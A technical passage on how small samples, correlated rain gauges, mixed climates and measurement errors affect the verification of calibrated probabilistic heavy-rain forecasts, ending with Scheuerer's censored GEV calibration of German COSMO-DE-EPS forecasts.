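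| Term | True value | Average error | Average error after correction | Standard deviation | Standard deviation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.0338 | +0.0032 | −0.0012 | 0.0124 | 0.0124 |
| RES | 0.0292 | +0.0032 | −0.0003 | 0.0084 | 0.0085 |
| UNC | 0.2100 | −0.0006 | +0.0002 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The formulas predict a bias of +0.0043 in REL and +0.0035 in RES. An average over 100 repeats has a standard error of about 0.0012 for REL and 0.0008 for RES, so the simulation agrees with the theory. The −0.0012 left in REL after correction could easily be due to chance.

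The correction removed most of the bias but hardly changed the standard deviations, which are much larger than the bias. It reduced the mean squared error of REL by only 5% and that of RES by 11%, and slightly increased that of UNC. Even after correction, a verifier with one sample of 250 forecasts could reasonably get any REL from about 0.01 to 0.06. The events occurred 30% of the time, so each sample contained about 75 of them, while many stations record fewer heavy-rain events than that in several years.

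Siegert's main contribution is a formula that estimates these standard deviations from a single sample. It treats each term as a function of a few totals, such as the number of forecasts and events in each class, and calculates how random variation in those totals affects the term. Error bars of two estimated standard deviations contained the true value in 91 to 97 of the 100 trials, close to the 95 expected. The method assumes that the totals are close to their expected values, so Siegert warns that it can be inaccurate in small samples.

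Siegert then applied it to real temperatures in Dresden. A simple statistical model, fitted to data from the 1980s, forecast one day ahead whether each day's maximum temperature in the 1990s would exceed the seasonal normal by a given amount. At a threshold of 5 °C, the event happened on about 17% of days, roughly 600 times. REL was 0.00091 before correction and 0.00041 after, with a standard deviation of 0.00045, so there was no clear sign of unreliability. The estimate of resolution was far more precise, at 0.0537 with a standard deviation of 0.0034. Siegert still considered the error bars relatively wide for more than 3,000 days of data, and noted that most evaluations have much less data.

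The analysis covered thresholds from 0 to 15 °C. The temperature differences had a standard deviation of 4.7 °C in the 1980s. If they followed a bell curve, they would exceed 10 °C on about 60 days in ten years and 15 °C on two or three. RES shrinks along with UNC at the highest thresholds, so its error bars can look short there even though the estimate is very poor. With three events, the base rate alone has a standard error of 58% of its value. Siegert's approximation is also least trustworthy at these thresholds, because it relies on very small totals.

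### How many days it takes to show skill

Simulations in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) showed that, for infrequent events, it takes a few hundred pairs of forecasts and observations to support the simplest claim about a forecast, that it beats the base rate. The paper also gives an exact formula for the sampling variance of the Brier score, which the American verification software MET uses, according to METplus' *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*. The score is an average of N squared errors, so its variance is the variance of those errors divided by N.

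In the 1,000-day example, the squared errors have a variance of 0.0181. The standard error of the Brier score is therefore 0.0043, and its 95% range is about 0.030 to 0.046. The standard error of the skill score takes a further step to calculate because the score's reference, the uncertainty term, comes from the same 50 events. If the sample contains more events than usual, both the Brier score and the reference tend to rise, and part of the error cancels. A first-order calculation gives the skill score of 0.20 a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% range of 0.06 to 0.34.

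Bradley and colleagues note that the skill score, unlike the Brier score, is biased. In this example it is about 0.006 too low on average, which is negligible compared with the standard error.

About 500 days with 25 events would be just enough to put a skill score of 0.20 two standard errors above zero, which fits the rule of a few hundred. But if the true score is 0.20, an estimate from 500 days would fall below that about half the time, and the test would then miss the forecaster's real skill. An 80% chance of detecting that skill takes about 1,000 days.

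The rule also depends on how rare "infrequent" events are. Suppose a higher threshold makes both the events and the non-zero forecasts ten times rarer, with five events in 1,000 days. The skill score would be about 0.24 and its standard error about 0.23. Getting the same precision as before would take roughly 10,000 days, or 27 years, and would show only that the forecast is better than the long-run average.

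### Checking one part of the reliability curve

The skill score averages over every day in the sample. A point on the reliability diagram can use only the days with that forecast, so checking a particular probability takes far more data. The standard error of an observed frequency is

√(π(1 − π)/n)

where n is now the number of days with that forecast. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on 20 days, and the true frequency is 30%. The standard error is 0.10, and the 95% uncertainty is about ±20 points. The ± formula is only approximate for so few cases. MET uses a better one, Wilson's interval, which runs from 15% to 52% if the event happened on six of the 20 days. These data could not tell a user whether "30%" means one chance in six or one in two.

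To reduce the uncertainty to ±5 points, the number of forecasts has to be

n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

A service might issue this forecast for ordinary rain often enough to collect 323 cases in a few years, but a probability near 30% may be rare when the threshold is high. If it is issued on one day in 500, collecting 323 cases takes 161,500 independent days, or about 440 years at one place. Even a margin of ±10 points would require 81 cases, or about 110 years.

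The lower end of the curve is much easier to check. Suppose the true risk is 1% on the 80% of days with the lowest forecast. Estimating it to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 such days, or a little over five years of data. A station record can therefore provide good evidence that low probabilities are reliable but almost none about the high ones, which are more likely to make someone act.

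A calibration method can avoid part of this problem by assuming a shape for the curve, but testing that assumption at 30% would still require the 323 cases.

### Why events count for more than days

A long record of dry days does little to reduce these errors. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, measured the power of tests for whether a variable is related to a rare event. Power is the chance of detecting a relation that exists. If the variable is a rain forecast, this amounts to testing whether the forecast has any resolution.

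With 50 events, the power of two standard correlation tests stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as Huang and colleagues increased the total sample to 20,000. When they kept the total at 20,000 and raised the number of events to 500, the power reached 1.

The reason is clear from a comparison of two averages. In one of their simulations, the variable has a standard deviation of 1, and its average differs by 0.3 between events and non-events. With n₁ events and n₀ non-events, the standard error of the difference is

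√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

The standard error is 0.145 with 50 events in 1,000 cases and 0.142 with 50 events in 20,000 cases. The extra 19,000 non-events barely reduce it because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 events. A true difference of 0.3 is then about two standard errors, which gives a power of 0.56. With 500 events, the standard error falls to 0.045.

Non-events are so plentiful that a researcher can discard most of them. Huang and colleagues studied a data set on a cancer-related gene with 143 events and 16,449 non-events. They kept only 715 of the non-events and got results similar to those from the full data.

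The rule needs a qualification for probability forecasts, because some days without heavy rain matter a great deal. In the 1,000-day example, the 50 days with a 60% forecast account for 92% of the sampling variance of the skill score. Heavy rain fell on 24 of them, and the 26 days without it are just as necessary for judging whether 60% was the right probability. The 792 days without heavy rain that had a forecast of zero account for 0.03%. So the number of events is a good guide to how well a sample can measure resolution, but how well it can check the reliability of high probabilities depends on how often the forecaster issued them.

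Global data sets also contain few events if the threshold is extreme enough. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasts, counted how often temperatures and winds in 2020 broke earlier records, across every grid cell and time step. One reference data set had 7,754 cases of record heat, 1,084 of record cold and 2,676 of record wind. Only 62, 10 and 112 of these broke the old records by a larger margin. Even these totals overstate the number of separate events, since neighbouring cells often record the same one.

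### Consistency bars

Readers of a reliability diagram without error bars may mistake noise for a real pattern. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars, which show how far the points could stray if the forecasts were perfectly reliable. The simulation behind them keeps the forecast probabilities but draws new outcomes at random, so that a 20% forecast has exactly a 20% chance of being followed by rain. It recalculates the observed frequencies, repeats this many times, and marks the range that contains, say, 95% of the results for each probability class. Verkade (2023), in *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram*, obtains similar ranges from the Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of events when each day has its own probability.

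The bars can change which errors look serious. In the 1,000-day example, the 60% class is 12 points below the diagonal and the 20% class only 8 points below. But the 95% bar for the 60% class runs from about 46% to 74%, so its observed frequency of 48% is compatible with a reliable forecast. The bar for the 20% class runs from about 14% to 26%, and the observed 12% lies outside it. Eight events occurred in the zero class, whose bar has no width because even one event refutes a forecast of zero.

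At Tampere, 47% of the 34 days with a 70% forecast were wet. This is below the 95% consistency bar, which runs from about 55% to 85%, so these forecasts were probably too high.

Consistency bars test each class separately, not the whole curve. If a diagram has ten points with 90% bars, a perfectly reliable forecast has a 65% chance of at least one point falling outside its bar. A point can also fall inside its bar when the forecast is unreliable. With 20 forecasts of 30%, the 95% bar runs from 10% to 50%. If the true risk on those days were 45%, the observed frequency would still fall inside the bar about three times in four. When warnings are rare, the diagram can therefore rule out little.

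### CORP: letting the data choose the bins

The choice of bins is a separate source of error. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew reliability diagrams for one set of calibrated one-day-ahead forecasts of any rain at Niamey, Niger, covering the 92 days from July to September 2016. The curves for 9, 10 and 11 equal bins differed drastically.

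Their alternative, called CORP, assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises. It starts with a separate class for each forecast value, in increasing order. Whenever a class has a lower observed frequency than the class below it, CORP merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies no longer decrease. At Tampere, it would first merge the 50% and 60% forecasts into one class with 14 wet days out of 44, and the dip in the curve would disappear.

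CORP requires no choices from the verifier, so two people with the same data get the same diagram. It also decomposes the score exactly. Its miscalibration and discrimination terms correspond to REL and RES, with the frequencies in the merged classes as the corrected forecasts, and neither term can be negative. In simulations with 128 to 8,192 forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than ordinary binning in nearly all cases, except that binning with very few bins did slightly better when the curve was nearly flat.

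At Niamey, CORP gave these results for the raw ECMWF ensemble, a calibrated version of it, and a statistical forecast that did not use the weather model:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

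Calibration appears to have removed most of the miscalibration and a third of the discrimination. The drop in miscalibration is large, but the loss of discrimination is doubtful. In Siegert's simulation, RES had a standard deviation of 0.0084 with 250 forecasts, which would correspond to about 0.014 with 92, the same size as the apparent loss. This comparison is rough, because the simulation used different forecasts and events and both versions here covered the same 92 days, but a loss of this size is weak evidence that calibration blurred the forecasts.

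CORP does not remove the bias caused by a small sample. If the observed frequencies already rise from class to class, its terms equal REL and RES. For the 1,000 days it therefore gives a miscalibration of 0.00176, including the 0.00037 of noise. Forecasts from a smooth calibration curve, which nearly all have different values, make overfitting easier. For example, if heavy rain followed the highest forecast in the sample, CORP assigns that forecast a frequency of 100%, whatever its original value.

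An example in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) shows that estimates of miscalibration can be too low or too high. The true miscalibration was 1.227 in the example's units. One estimate, based on the distance between the forecasts and their recalibrated values, was 0.993. The other, which also used the observations that had determined the recalibration, was 1.259.

The width of the uncertainty bands also depends on the kind of forecast. If the forecasts use only a few fixed probabilities, the typical error of the CORP curve shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the probabilities are continuous, the error shrinks with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as much. The bands also assume that the cases are independent, or at least that their order does not matter.

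*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) replaces the step-shaped curve with a straight line, which is less prone to overfitting. This made possible the first formal tests of whether two forecasts differ in miscalibration or in discrimination. Testing one component can reveal a difference that a test of the total score misses. In the paper's study of American inflation forecasts, professionals and consumers had similar calibration, and their total scores typically did not differ significantly, but the professionals discriminated significantly better.

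Comparing raw and calibrated rain forecasts requires a test of equal discrimination, but the straight line complicates this. A one-to-one relabelling can change the discrimination term if it bends the relation between forecast and frequency. For the 1,000 days, the term is 0.01103 with the original labels and 0.01126 with the corrected ones, although the forecasts separate the days equally well. The difference is small here but would be larger for a strongly curved correction. The tests also rely on large-sample theory, and a year with 20 days of heavy rain is a small sample however many dry days it contains.

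## Pooled samples: dependent stations, mixed climates and uncertain rain measurements

If the base rate is 1%, a single gauge records heavy rain on only three or four days a year. By the sampling formulas for independent cases, it would then take decades to check even a moderately high forecast probability. Verifiers therefore pool many gauges and count each gauge on each day as a case. Over 365 days, 1,136 gauges give 414,640 pairs of forecasts and observations, including more than 4,000 events.

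The pool contains much less information than these totals suggest. One storm can bring heavy rain to hundreds of gauges, wet and dry places have different base rates of heavy rain, and all the measurements may share the same errors.

### One storm, many gauges

Suppose that m gauges report each day, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ in the quantity the verifier is averaging, such as the squared error. If each value has variance σ², the day's average has variance

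(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent gauges it would be σ²/m. Dividing the number of pairs, n, by the extra factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible. For an event with a base rate of 1%, it means that when one gauge exceeds the threshold, each of the others has about a 6% chance of exceeding it too. But with 1,136 gauges the factor is 57.75, so the pool is worth only about 7,200 independent pairs. The 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

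| Assumed correlation within a day | Effective sample size | Independent cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 414,640 | 1,136 |
| 0.01 | 33,600 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 7,200 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 1,800 | 5 |

With a correlation of 0.05, the 4,146 expected events give an estimate of the base rate only as precise as 72 independent events would, so the 95% uncertainty of a 1% base rate grows from ±0.03 to ±0.23 percentage points.

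Doubling the number of gauges would raise the effective sample size by less than 1%, because even an unlimited number could provide at most 1/ρ, or 20, independent cases a day. A second year of data would double the effective sample size. The correlation is high between neighbouring gauges and close to zero between gauges on opposite sides of a large country, but the formula still works if ρ is the average over all pairs.

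Some verifiers give less weight to gauges in dense clusters. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, did this for American stations so that regions with many gauges would not dominate the result. The weighted score represents the whole country more evenly, but the gauges are still not independent.

### Resampling whole days

Verifiers rarely know ρ, but they can estimate the uncertainty from the data with a bootstrap. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores* describes the ordinary version, which draws N pairs with replacement from the N in the sample, calculates the score, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. Because this method treats every pair as independent, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of about 7.6 in the example with a correlation of 0.05.

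A block bootstrap draws whole days instead. Each of the 365 draws includes all 1,136 gauges for that day, so readings from the same storm stay together and the verifier doesn't need to know how strongly the gauges are correlated. To compare raw and calibrated forecasts, the program scores both on the same days and records the difference, which cancels much of the variation due to the weather.

Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker, in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, used this method for rain forecasts across the United States. Most of their forecasts were a week apart, so they could reasonably treat the days as independent. For their daily forecasts, they relied on earlier evidence that errors at short lead times are independent from one day to the next. They had not checked this for longer lead times, and warned that the intervals for those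 forecasts might be slightly too narrow.

Blocks of several days account for longer wet spells but leave fewer blocks to draw from. A 92-day summer contains only about 31 three-day blocks. CAWCR cautions that the method works only if the correlation extends over a much shorter period than the sample.

A bootstrap can also only resample the storms that happened, which is a problem for extreme rain. Suppose all the cases above 50 mm fell on three days of the year. About 5% of the resampled years would contain none of those days, and no resampled year could contain a kind of storm that the real year lacked. The bootstrap interval therefore leaves out much of the year-to-year variation.

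### Testing the difference between two forecasts

In 1999 the meteorologist Thomas Hamill proposed a related test in a paper on hypothesis tests for rain forecasts. For each day, the two systems' results are either swapped at all locations or left alone, at random. The difference between their total scores is then recalculated, and this is repeated many times. If the systems are equally good, swapping makes no difference on average, so the results show how large a difference chance could produce. The method is still in use, and Moninger's *Contingency-table based statistical significance calculations in our Vx* describes applying it to comparisons between weather models.

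A few storms can prove little under this test. Suppose the raw and calibrated forecasts differ only on five stormy days, and the calibrated ones are better on all five. Of the 32 possible arrangements under random swapping, 2 give a difference at least as large in one direction or the other. The p-value is therefore 0.06, just above the usual 5% threshold, however many gauges recorded each storm.

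Swapping by day handles the dependence between gauges but assumes that the days are independent. If the same system does better for several days during a wet spell, the test makes the result look more significant than it is. Gilleland, Hering and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the tests*, note that output from weather models is seldom independent in time and that most standard tests ignore such complications. Loveday and Hertneky dealt with both kinds of dependence by averaging over the stations at each time, then applying a test that allows for correlation from one time to the next. The averaging reduced their data from many stations and 973 model runs to a single series for each lead time.

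### When wet days follow wet days

*Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score* (Wilks, 2010) examines how this second kind of dependence affects the Brier score. A poor forecast may have nearly independent errors even when the weather persists, but a good forecast of persistent weather must persist too. Wilks found that the dependence makes uncorrected confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small, and derived effective sample sizes for both the Brier score and the skill score. The correction gets larger as forecasts become more accurate and as the event becomes rarer.

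A standard formula for persistent series gives an idea of the size. If each day's value has a correlation of r with the previous day's, and the correlation dies away geometrically, n days are worth

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.2, a year is worth 243 days. If this applied to the daily averages in the pooled example, the 7,200 effective pairs would fall to about 4,800.

Wilks also found that dependence affects the skill score less than the Brier score, and that tests based on the skill score are more likely to detect real skill. This advantage was substantial for weak forecasts of rare events, which makes the skill score the better choice for heavy rain. But the correction only accounts for dependence in time, so applying it to 414,640 pairs as if the gauges were independent would still greatly understate the uncertainty.

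### Knowledge of climate can look like forecast skill

Even a pool of independent cases can give the wrong answer if the places have different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than give each island's long-run frequencies. Suppose the average temperature is one standard deviation above the threshold on one island and one below it on the other, so the event occurs on 84% of days on the first and 16% on the second. The pooled base rate is 50%, and forecasting it everywhere gives a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasting each island's own base rate gives 0.134, for an apparent skill score of 0.47. All of this apparent skill comes from resolution, although the forecasts never distinguish one day from another on either island.

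The same effect is smaller for rare events. If heavy rain falls on 1% of days at half the gauges and 9% at the other half, forecasting each gauge's own base rate gives a pooled skill score of 0.034. That could still be a third of the skill of a system that scores 0.10.

It also matters for judging calibration, because it explains how separate corrections at the mountain and valley stations discussed earlier raised their pooled RES. Pooling can also hide unreliability. If both stations get the same number of 20% forecasts, and heavy rain follows 30% of them at one station and 10% at the other, the pooled REL is zero, although each station's own REL is 0.01.

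Hamill and colleagues point out that the split into REL, RES and UNC implicitly assumes the same base rate for every case. The arithmetic still works when places with different base rates are pooled, but part of RES then measures the differences between those places.

The weighting causes a second distortion, even if the reference forecast uses each gauge's own base rate. The ordinary calculation adds up the Brier scores before dividing, so each gauge counts in proportion to its own uncertainty. In the example with base rates of 1% and 9%, the wetter half has 89% of the weight. A calibration that works well at the wet gauges and badly at the dry ones would get a good overall score.

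Hamill and Juras show how much this matters for real rain forecasts, using the equitable threat score, which measures the proportion of events that yes-or-no forecasts get right, after allowing for hits expected by chance. They scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States, in January and February from 1979 to 2003. Pooling every grid point gave a score of 0.415. They then split the same forecasts into six sets of grid points, grouped so that base rates were similar within each group, and the average of the six scores was about 0.28.

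### Scoring within groups

The same remedy works for the Brier skill score. The verifier sorts the places into groups with similar base rates, calculates a skill score for each group and takes the average:

BSS = Σ u_s (1 − BS_s / BS_ref,s)

where u_s is the share of cases in group s. Forecasts that contain only climate information now score about zero, and a dry place counts as much as a wet one. Hamill and colleagues used ten groups in their American study. The groups need not be regions, so two distant gauges can belong to the same one, which helps to keep each group large.

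Grouping still loses some of the benefit of pooling, since each group has fewer events. Hamill and Juras warn that the skill scores of small groups can be erratic, and that their average may be sensitive to outliers. For example, if a very dry group has a base rate of 0.1% and the forecast is always 5%, the group's skill score is −2.4. If that group had a tenth of the cases, it alone would lower the overall skill by 0.24.

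The group's base rate is also hard to estimate from a short sample. If it comes from the same days as the verification, the reference forecast has an unfair advantage because it already includes the number of events that occurred. Hamill and Juras recommend using a long independent record if one exists. They also suggest checking, before using any score, that it gives zero to forecasts based on climate alone.

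### Fixed amounts or local percentiles

Another way to equalize the base rates is to replace the fixed 15 mm threshold with the amount that rain exceeds in a given share of periods at each place. Loveday and Hertneky used the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall, which rain exceeds, by definition, about 15 and 1.5 times a year.

A percentile makes sense where people and drainage systems are used to the local climate, and Loveday and Hertneky note that some weather services base their warnings on such thresholds. But someone who must close an underpass when 15 mm falls needs the probability of 15 mm. At a dry station the 99th percentile may be too little rain to cause any damage, and good results there would not show that the system can forecast floods. Hamill and Juras, who also recommend percentiles, concede that changing the event may leave the researcher's original question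 unanswered. An annual percentile also mixes the seasons, so if most heavy rain falls in summer, a forecaster can gain apparent skill just by giving higher probabilities then.

High percentiles are difficult to estimate too. Three years of six-hour totals contain only four or five values above the 99.9th percentile. Many American stations did not have long enough records, so Loveday and Hertneky took their thresholds from 1990–2020 data in ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining a model with observations. If the ERA5 thresholds are too low at some stations, the gauges there will exceed them more than 1% of the time, and the base rates will again differ between stations.

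### Four ways to measure heavy rain

The choice of rain data can change which cases count as events. Gauges measure rain directly, but wind carries some of it past them. *The accuracy of weather radar in heavy rain* (Schleiss, Olsson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the loss is usually 5–10% but can exceed 30% in heavy rain. Gauges also miss storms that fall between them. Germany's gauge network recorded only 17.3% of the hourly heavy-rain events from 2001 to 2018. Missing these storms does not affect the score of a forecast for the gauge's own location, but it makes a correct warning for a whole district look like a false alarm.

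Radar covers the gaps between gauges but tends to give lower amounts. Schleiss and colleagues compared six radar products with gauges in the 50 most intense events in each of Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden. The radar amounts were 17–44% lower overall and 44–67% lower at the peaks. In five of the six products the error grew with rain intensity, even though the products had been adjusted to gauges. The most likely cause is a fixed formula for converting radar echoes into rain, which ignores changes in drop size.

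Part of the difference arises because a gauge samples a point, while radar samples a much larger volume. After allowing for this, Schleiss and colleagues estimate that the true overall bias could be as low as 10%. They also chose the events by their peaks at the gauges, which favours cases where the gauge caught the most intense rain. But they matched each gauge with the best of the four nearest radar pixels, which makes the radar look better.

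Satellites cover the oceans and countries with few gauges. Touma (2018) cites studies in which satellite data showed extreme rain more often than ground and radar measurements did, while maps interpolated from gauges consistently underestimated extremes, especially where gauges were sparse. Satellites and reanalyses also often put extreme rain on the wrong day or in the wrong place. *Representation of Precipitation Characteristics and Extremes in Regional Reanalyses* found that data sets that did not rely on stations had no skill in detecting extreme events at a scale of one day and 0.25° (roughly 25 km). They began to show skill at three days and 1.25°.

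Reanalyses are convenient because they have no gaps, but their rain comes largely from a model. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a set of tests for forecasts of dangerous weather, warns that the ERA5 reanalysis does not directly use rain measurements such as those from radar, and that its rainfall often differs greatly from gauge measurements. Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, found that the 99th percentile of rainfall across the islands of Southeast Asia was less than half as high in ERA5 as in IMERG, a satellite data set. IMERG also has errors, so this does not show exactly how far ERA5 is from the truth. But the gap is large enough that a threshold could be extreme in one data set and fairly ordinary in the other.

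### How missed events change REL and RES

CAWCR notes that verifiers usually ignore observation errors, which is acceptable when these are much smaller than the forecast errors. It is risky to assume this at high thresholds. If a gauge loses 10% of the rain, 55.6 mm must fall for it to record 50 mm. If storms above 50 mm exceed that threshold by 10 mm on average, with an exponential tail, the gauge misses 43% of them.

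Take a milder case, in which gauges miss 30% of events at random and never record a false one. Each observed frequency is then 0.7 times the true one, so RES falls to 0.7², or 49%, of its true value. For the 1,000-day example with perfectly calibrated forecasts of 1%, 12% and 48%, the expected effect is as follows:

| | True events | 30% of events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.050 | 0.035 |
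| REL | 0 | 0.00124 |
| RES | 0.01126 | 0.00552 |
| UNC | 0.04750 | 0.03378 |
| Brier skill score | 0.237 | 0.127 |

The forecast probabilities are perfectly reliable but seem too high. A calibration trained on the same gauges would lower a forecast of 48% to 34%. REL would drop to zero and the skill score would rise to 0.163, but users would get a probability well below the true risk. RES would stay at half its true value.

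Local percentiles help if the thresholds and the observations come from the same gauges. If a gauge always loses 10% of the rain, its threshold is also 10% too low, and the two errors cancel. They do not cancel if the loss varies with the wind, or if the thresholds come from another data set.

### A gauge is not a grid box

Even a perfect gauge would not measure quite what a model forecasts, because the gauge records rain at a point while the model gives an average over a grid box, within which rain can vary greatly. The most direct study of the consequences for ensemble forecasts is *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts*, by Ben Bouallegue, Haiden and colleagues, who used dense European gauge networks to estimate how far daily rain at a point differs from the average around it. For boxes of 18 km, the size in the ECMWF ensemble at the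 time, the standard deviation of the point amounts was about twice the square root of the average, with both in millimetres. When the average is 10 mm, the standard deviation is therefore about 6.3 mm.

Their fitted distribution shows why a perfect model can look overconfident. If every member correctly forecasts a box average of 25 mm, the raw probability of more than 20 mm is 100%, but a gauge in the box has only about a 66% chance of recording that much. If every member correctly forecasts 10 mm, the raw probability is zero, but the gauge has about a 7.5% chance of recording more than 20 mm.

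To allow for this, Ben Bouallegue and colleagues replaced each member's amount with a random draw from the distribution of point amounts around it. They then scored the original and adjusted forecasts against European gauges for summer 2018, using a bootstrap with three-day blocks. One day ahead, the adjustment improved the Brier score for amounts above 1 mm by 22% and the continuous ranked probability score, which covers all thresholds, by 12%. The improvement in the continuous ranked probability score was no longer significant after day 7. At longer lead times the forecast itself is more uncertain, so the mismatch matters less.

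In the five-day forecasts, the adjustment brought the reliability curve for 1 mm closer to the diagonal but made little difference at 20 mm. High forecast probabilities of more than 20 mm remained unreliable, which Ben Bouallegue and colleagues take as evidence of faults in the forecasting system. The forecasts did become better at distinguishing days above 20 mm from other days. Random draws add no information about the weather, but they depend on the members' rain amounts, so they can separate days that had the same raw probability.

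These numbers depend on the estimate of local variation. With a smaller estimate, based on radar and a fine-scale model, the 12% improvement fell to 9%. The results also come from a single summer, but they show that when a study scores raw and calibrated forecasts against gauges, some of the calibration's gain may come from translating box averages into point amounts. This translation is useful to anyone who wants a forecast for a particular place, but the gain from it does not mean that the model's box averages were wrong.

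Another way of allowing for the mismatch had almost the opposite effect on reliability. Santos and Ghelli (2011), in *Observational probability method to assess ensemble precipitation forecasts*, left the forecasts unchanged and replaced the single observation with the distribution of gauge amounts in the box. For both an ECMWF ensemble and a Spanish one, the resolution component improved but the reliability component became much worse, especially at low thresholds. One method assesses forecasts of rain at a point and the other assesses forecasts of rain across a box, so a verifier has to decide which forecast users need before choosing a correction.

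Forecasts can be unreliable even without a mismatch between boxes and points. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) avoided this mismatch by comparing ECMWF forecasts for West Africa with satellite rainfall estimates averaged over large areas. The raw probabilities of rain became reliable only for five-day totals over large areas, where some rain was almost certain anyway.

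None of these errors shrinks as the sample grows. In the example above, sampling noise adds about 0.0004 to REL with 1,000 independent days and about 0.000004 with 100,000, but missed events add 0.00124 in both cases. A larger sample therefore gives a narrower confidence interval around the wrong value. A second kind of measurement can reveal the problem, and it can also change which system scores better, as *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found for record heat.

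## A one-year experiment: calibrating German rain forecasts up to 15 mm in six hours

The earlier examples, with 1,136 gauges over 365 days, match the size of a real experiment. Scheuerer calibrated the German weather service's rain forecasts for every day of 2011 and compared them with gauge readings from across the country. The study circulated as a draft in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2014. Scheuerer concluded that calibration had improved reliability and kept the raw ensemble's good resolution at thresholds up to 15 mm in six hours.

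The forecasts came from COSMO-DE-EPS, a 20-member ensemble that had been in pre-operational use since December 2010. Its 2.8 km grid was fine enough to simulate thunderstorm clouds directly. The members differed in their model physics and in the global model that supplied the weather at the edges of the area. Preliminary studies had found that the members were slightly too similar to one another and tended to forecast somewhat too much rain.

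Scheuerer used one forecast a day, from the run started at midnight, for the total rain between 12 and 18 UTC. No record of several years existed for this ensemble, so Scheuerer fitted one set of parameters for the whole country to the preceding 30 days of data from all the gauges. This sample contains about 34,000 pairs of forecasts and observations but covers only 30 days of weather.

### A curve with a lump at zero

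In the generalized extreme value (GEV) curve that replaces the 20 members, before any adjustment for dry weather, the probability that rain stays at or below t is

G(t) = exp(−(1 + ξ(t − μ)/w)^(−1/ξ))

where μ sets the position, w the width and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is above zero, the tail is heavy, meaning that the chance of very large amounts falls off slowly. Statisticians use the term censoring for the method's step of moving all the probability below zero to exactly zero.

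Scheuerer ties the mean c of the uncensored curve and its width to the ensemble mean x̄, the share of dry members z, and the mean difference D, which is the average absolute difference between two members:

c = α₀ + α₁x̄ + α₂z

w = β₀ + β₁D

The position μ then follows from c, w and ξ. In the earlier example of two days with an ensemble mean of 10 mm, z and D are both zero when the members agree, but z is 0.5 and D is 10 mm when half forecast no rain and half forecast 20 mm. D is less sensitive than the standard deviation to a single outlying member, but still uses every member.

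The shape ξ has little effect on moderate amounts and a huge one on extreme amounts. Take a curve with c = 5 mm and w = 4 mm:

| Shape ξ | Chance of more than 15 mm | Chance of more than 50 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The two curves differ by a factor of less than two at 15 mm and of about 300 at 50 mm. Good results at 15 mm would therefore be weak evidence that the same curve works well at 50 mm. In Scheuerer's experiment, ξ followed a seasonal cycle and was not always positive.

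### Fitting by the continuous ranked probability score

Scheuerer chose the six parameters by minimizing the average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over the training sample. If F(t) is the forecast probability that rain stays at or below t, and y is the observed amount, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt

where 1[t ≥ y] is 1 for thresholds at or above the observed amount and 0 below it. For each threshold, the integrand is the Brier score, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. It has the same unit as rain, and lower is better. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 0 and 10 mm, and 4 mm falls. F is 0.5 between 0 and 10 mm, so the squared error is 0.25 over the whole 10 mm, and the CRPS is 2.5 mm. For a forecast of a single amount, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

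Scheuerer preferred the CRPS because a few very bad forecasts do not dominate it and it can handle a distribution that gives exactly zero rain a positive probability. The CRPS also has an exact formula for the censored GEV distribution, which makes the fitting fast.

High thresholds contribute little to the CRPS, which is a drawback for heavy rain. Suppose rain falls in 30% of six-hour periods, and the amounts in those periods follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 mm. More than 15 mm then falls in 0.2% of all periods, and thresholds above 15 mm contribute only 0.8% of the CRPS of a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequencies. A fitting program could therefore get the tail badly wrong and barely worsen the score.

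Even with 34,000 pairs, some of the fitted parameters fluctuated unrealistically from day to day. Scheuerer therefore started from the previous day's parameters and let the optimization program take only one step towards the new optimum. This made the parameters smoother and improved the verification scores. It also means that each day's curve partly reflects weather from before the 30-day window.

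### Two rival methods

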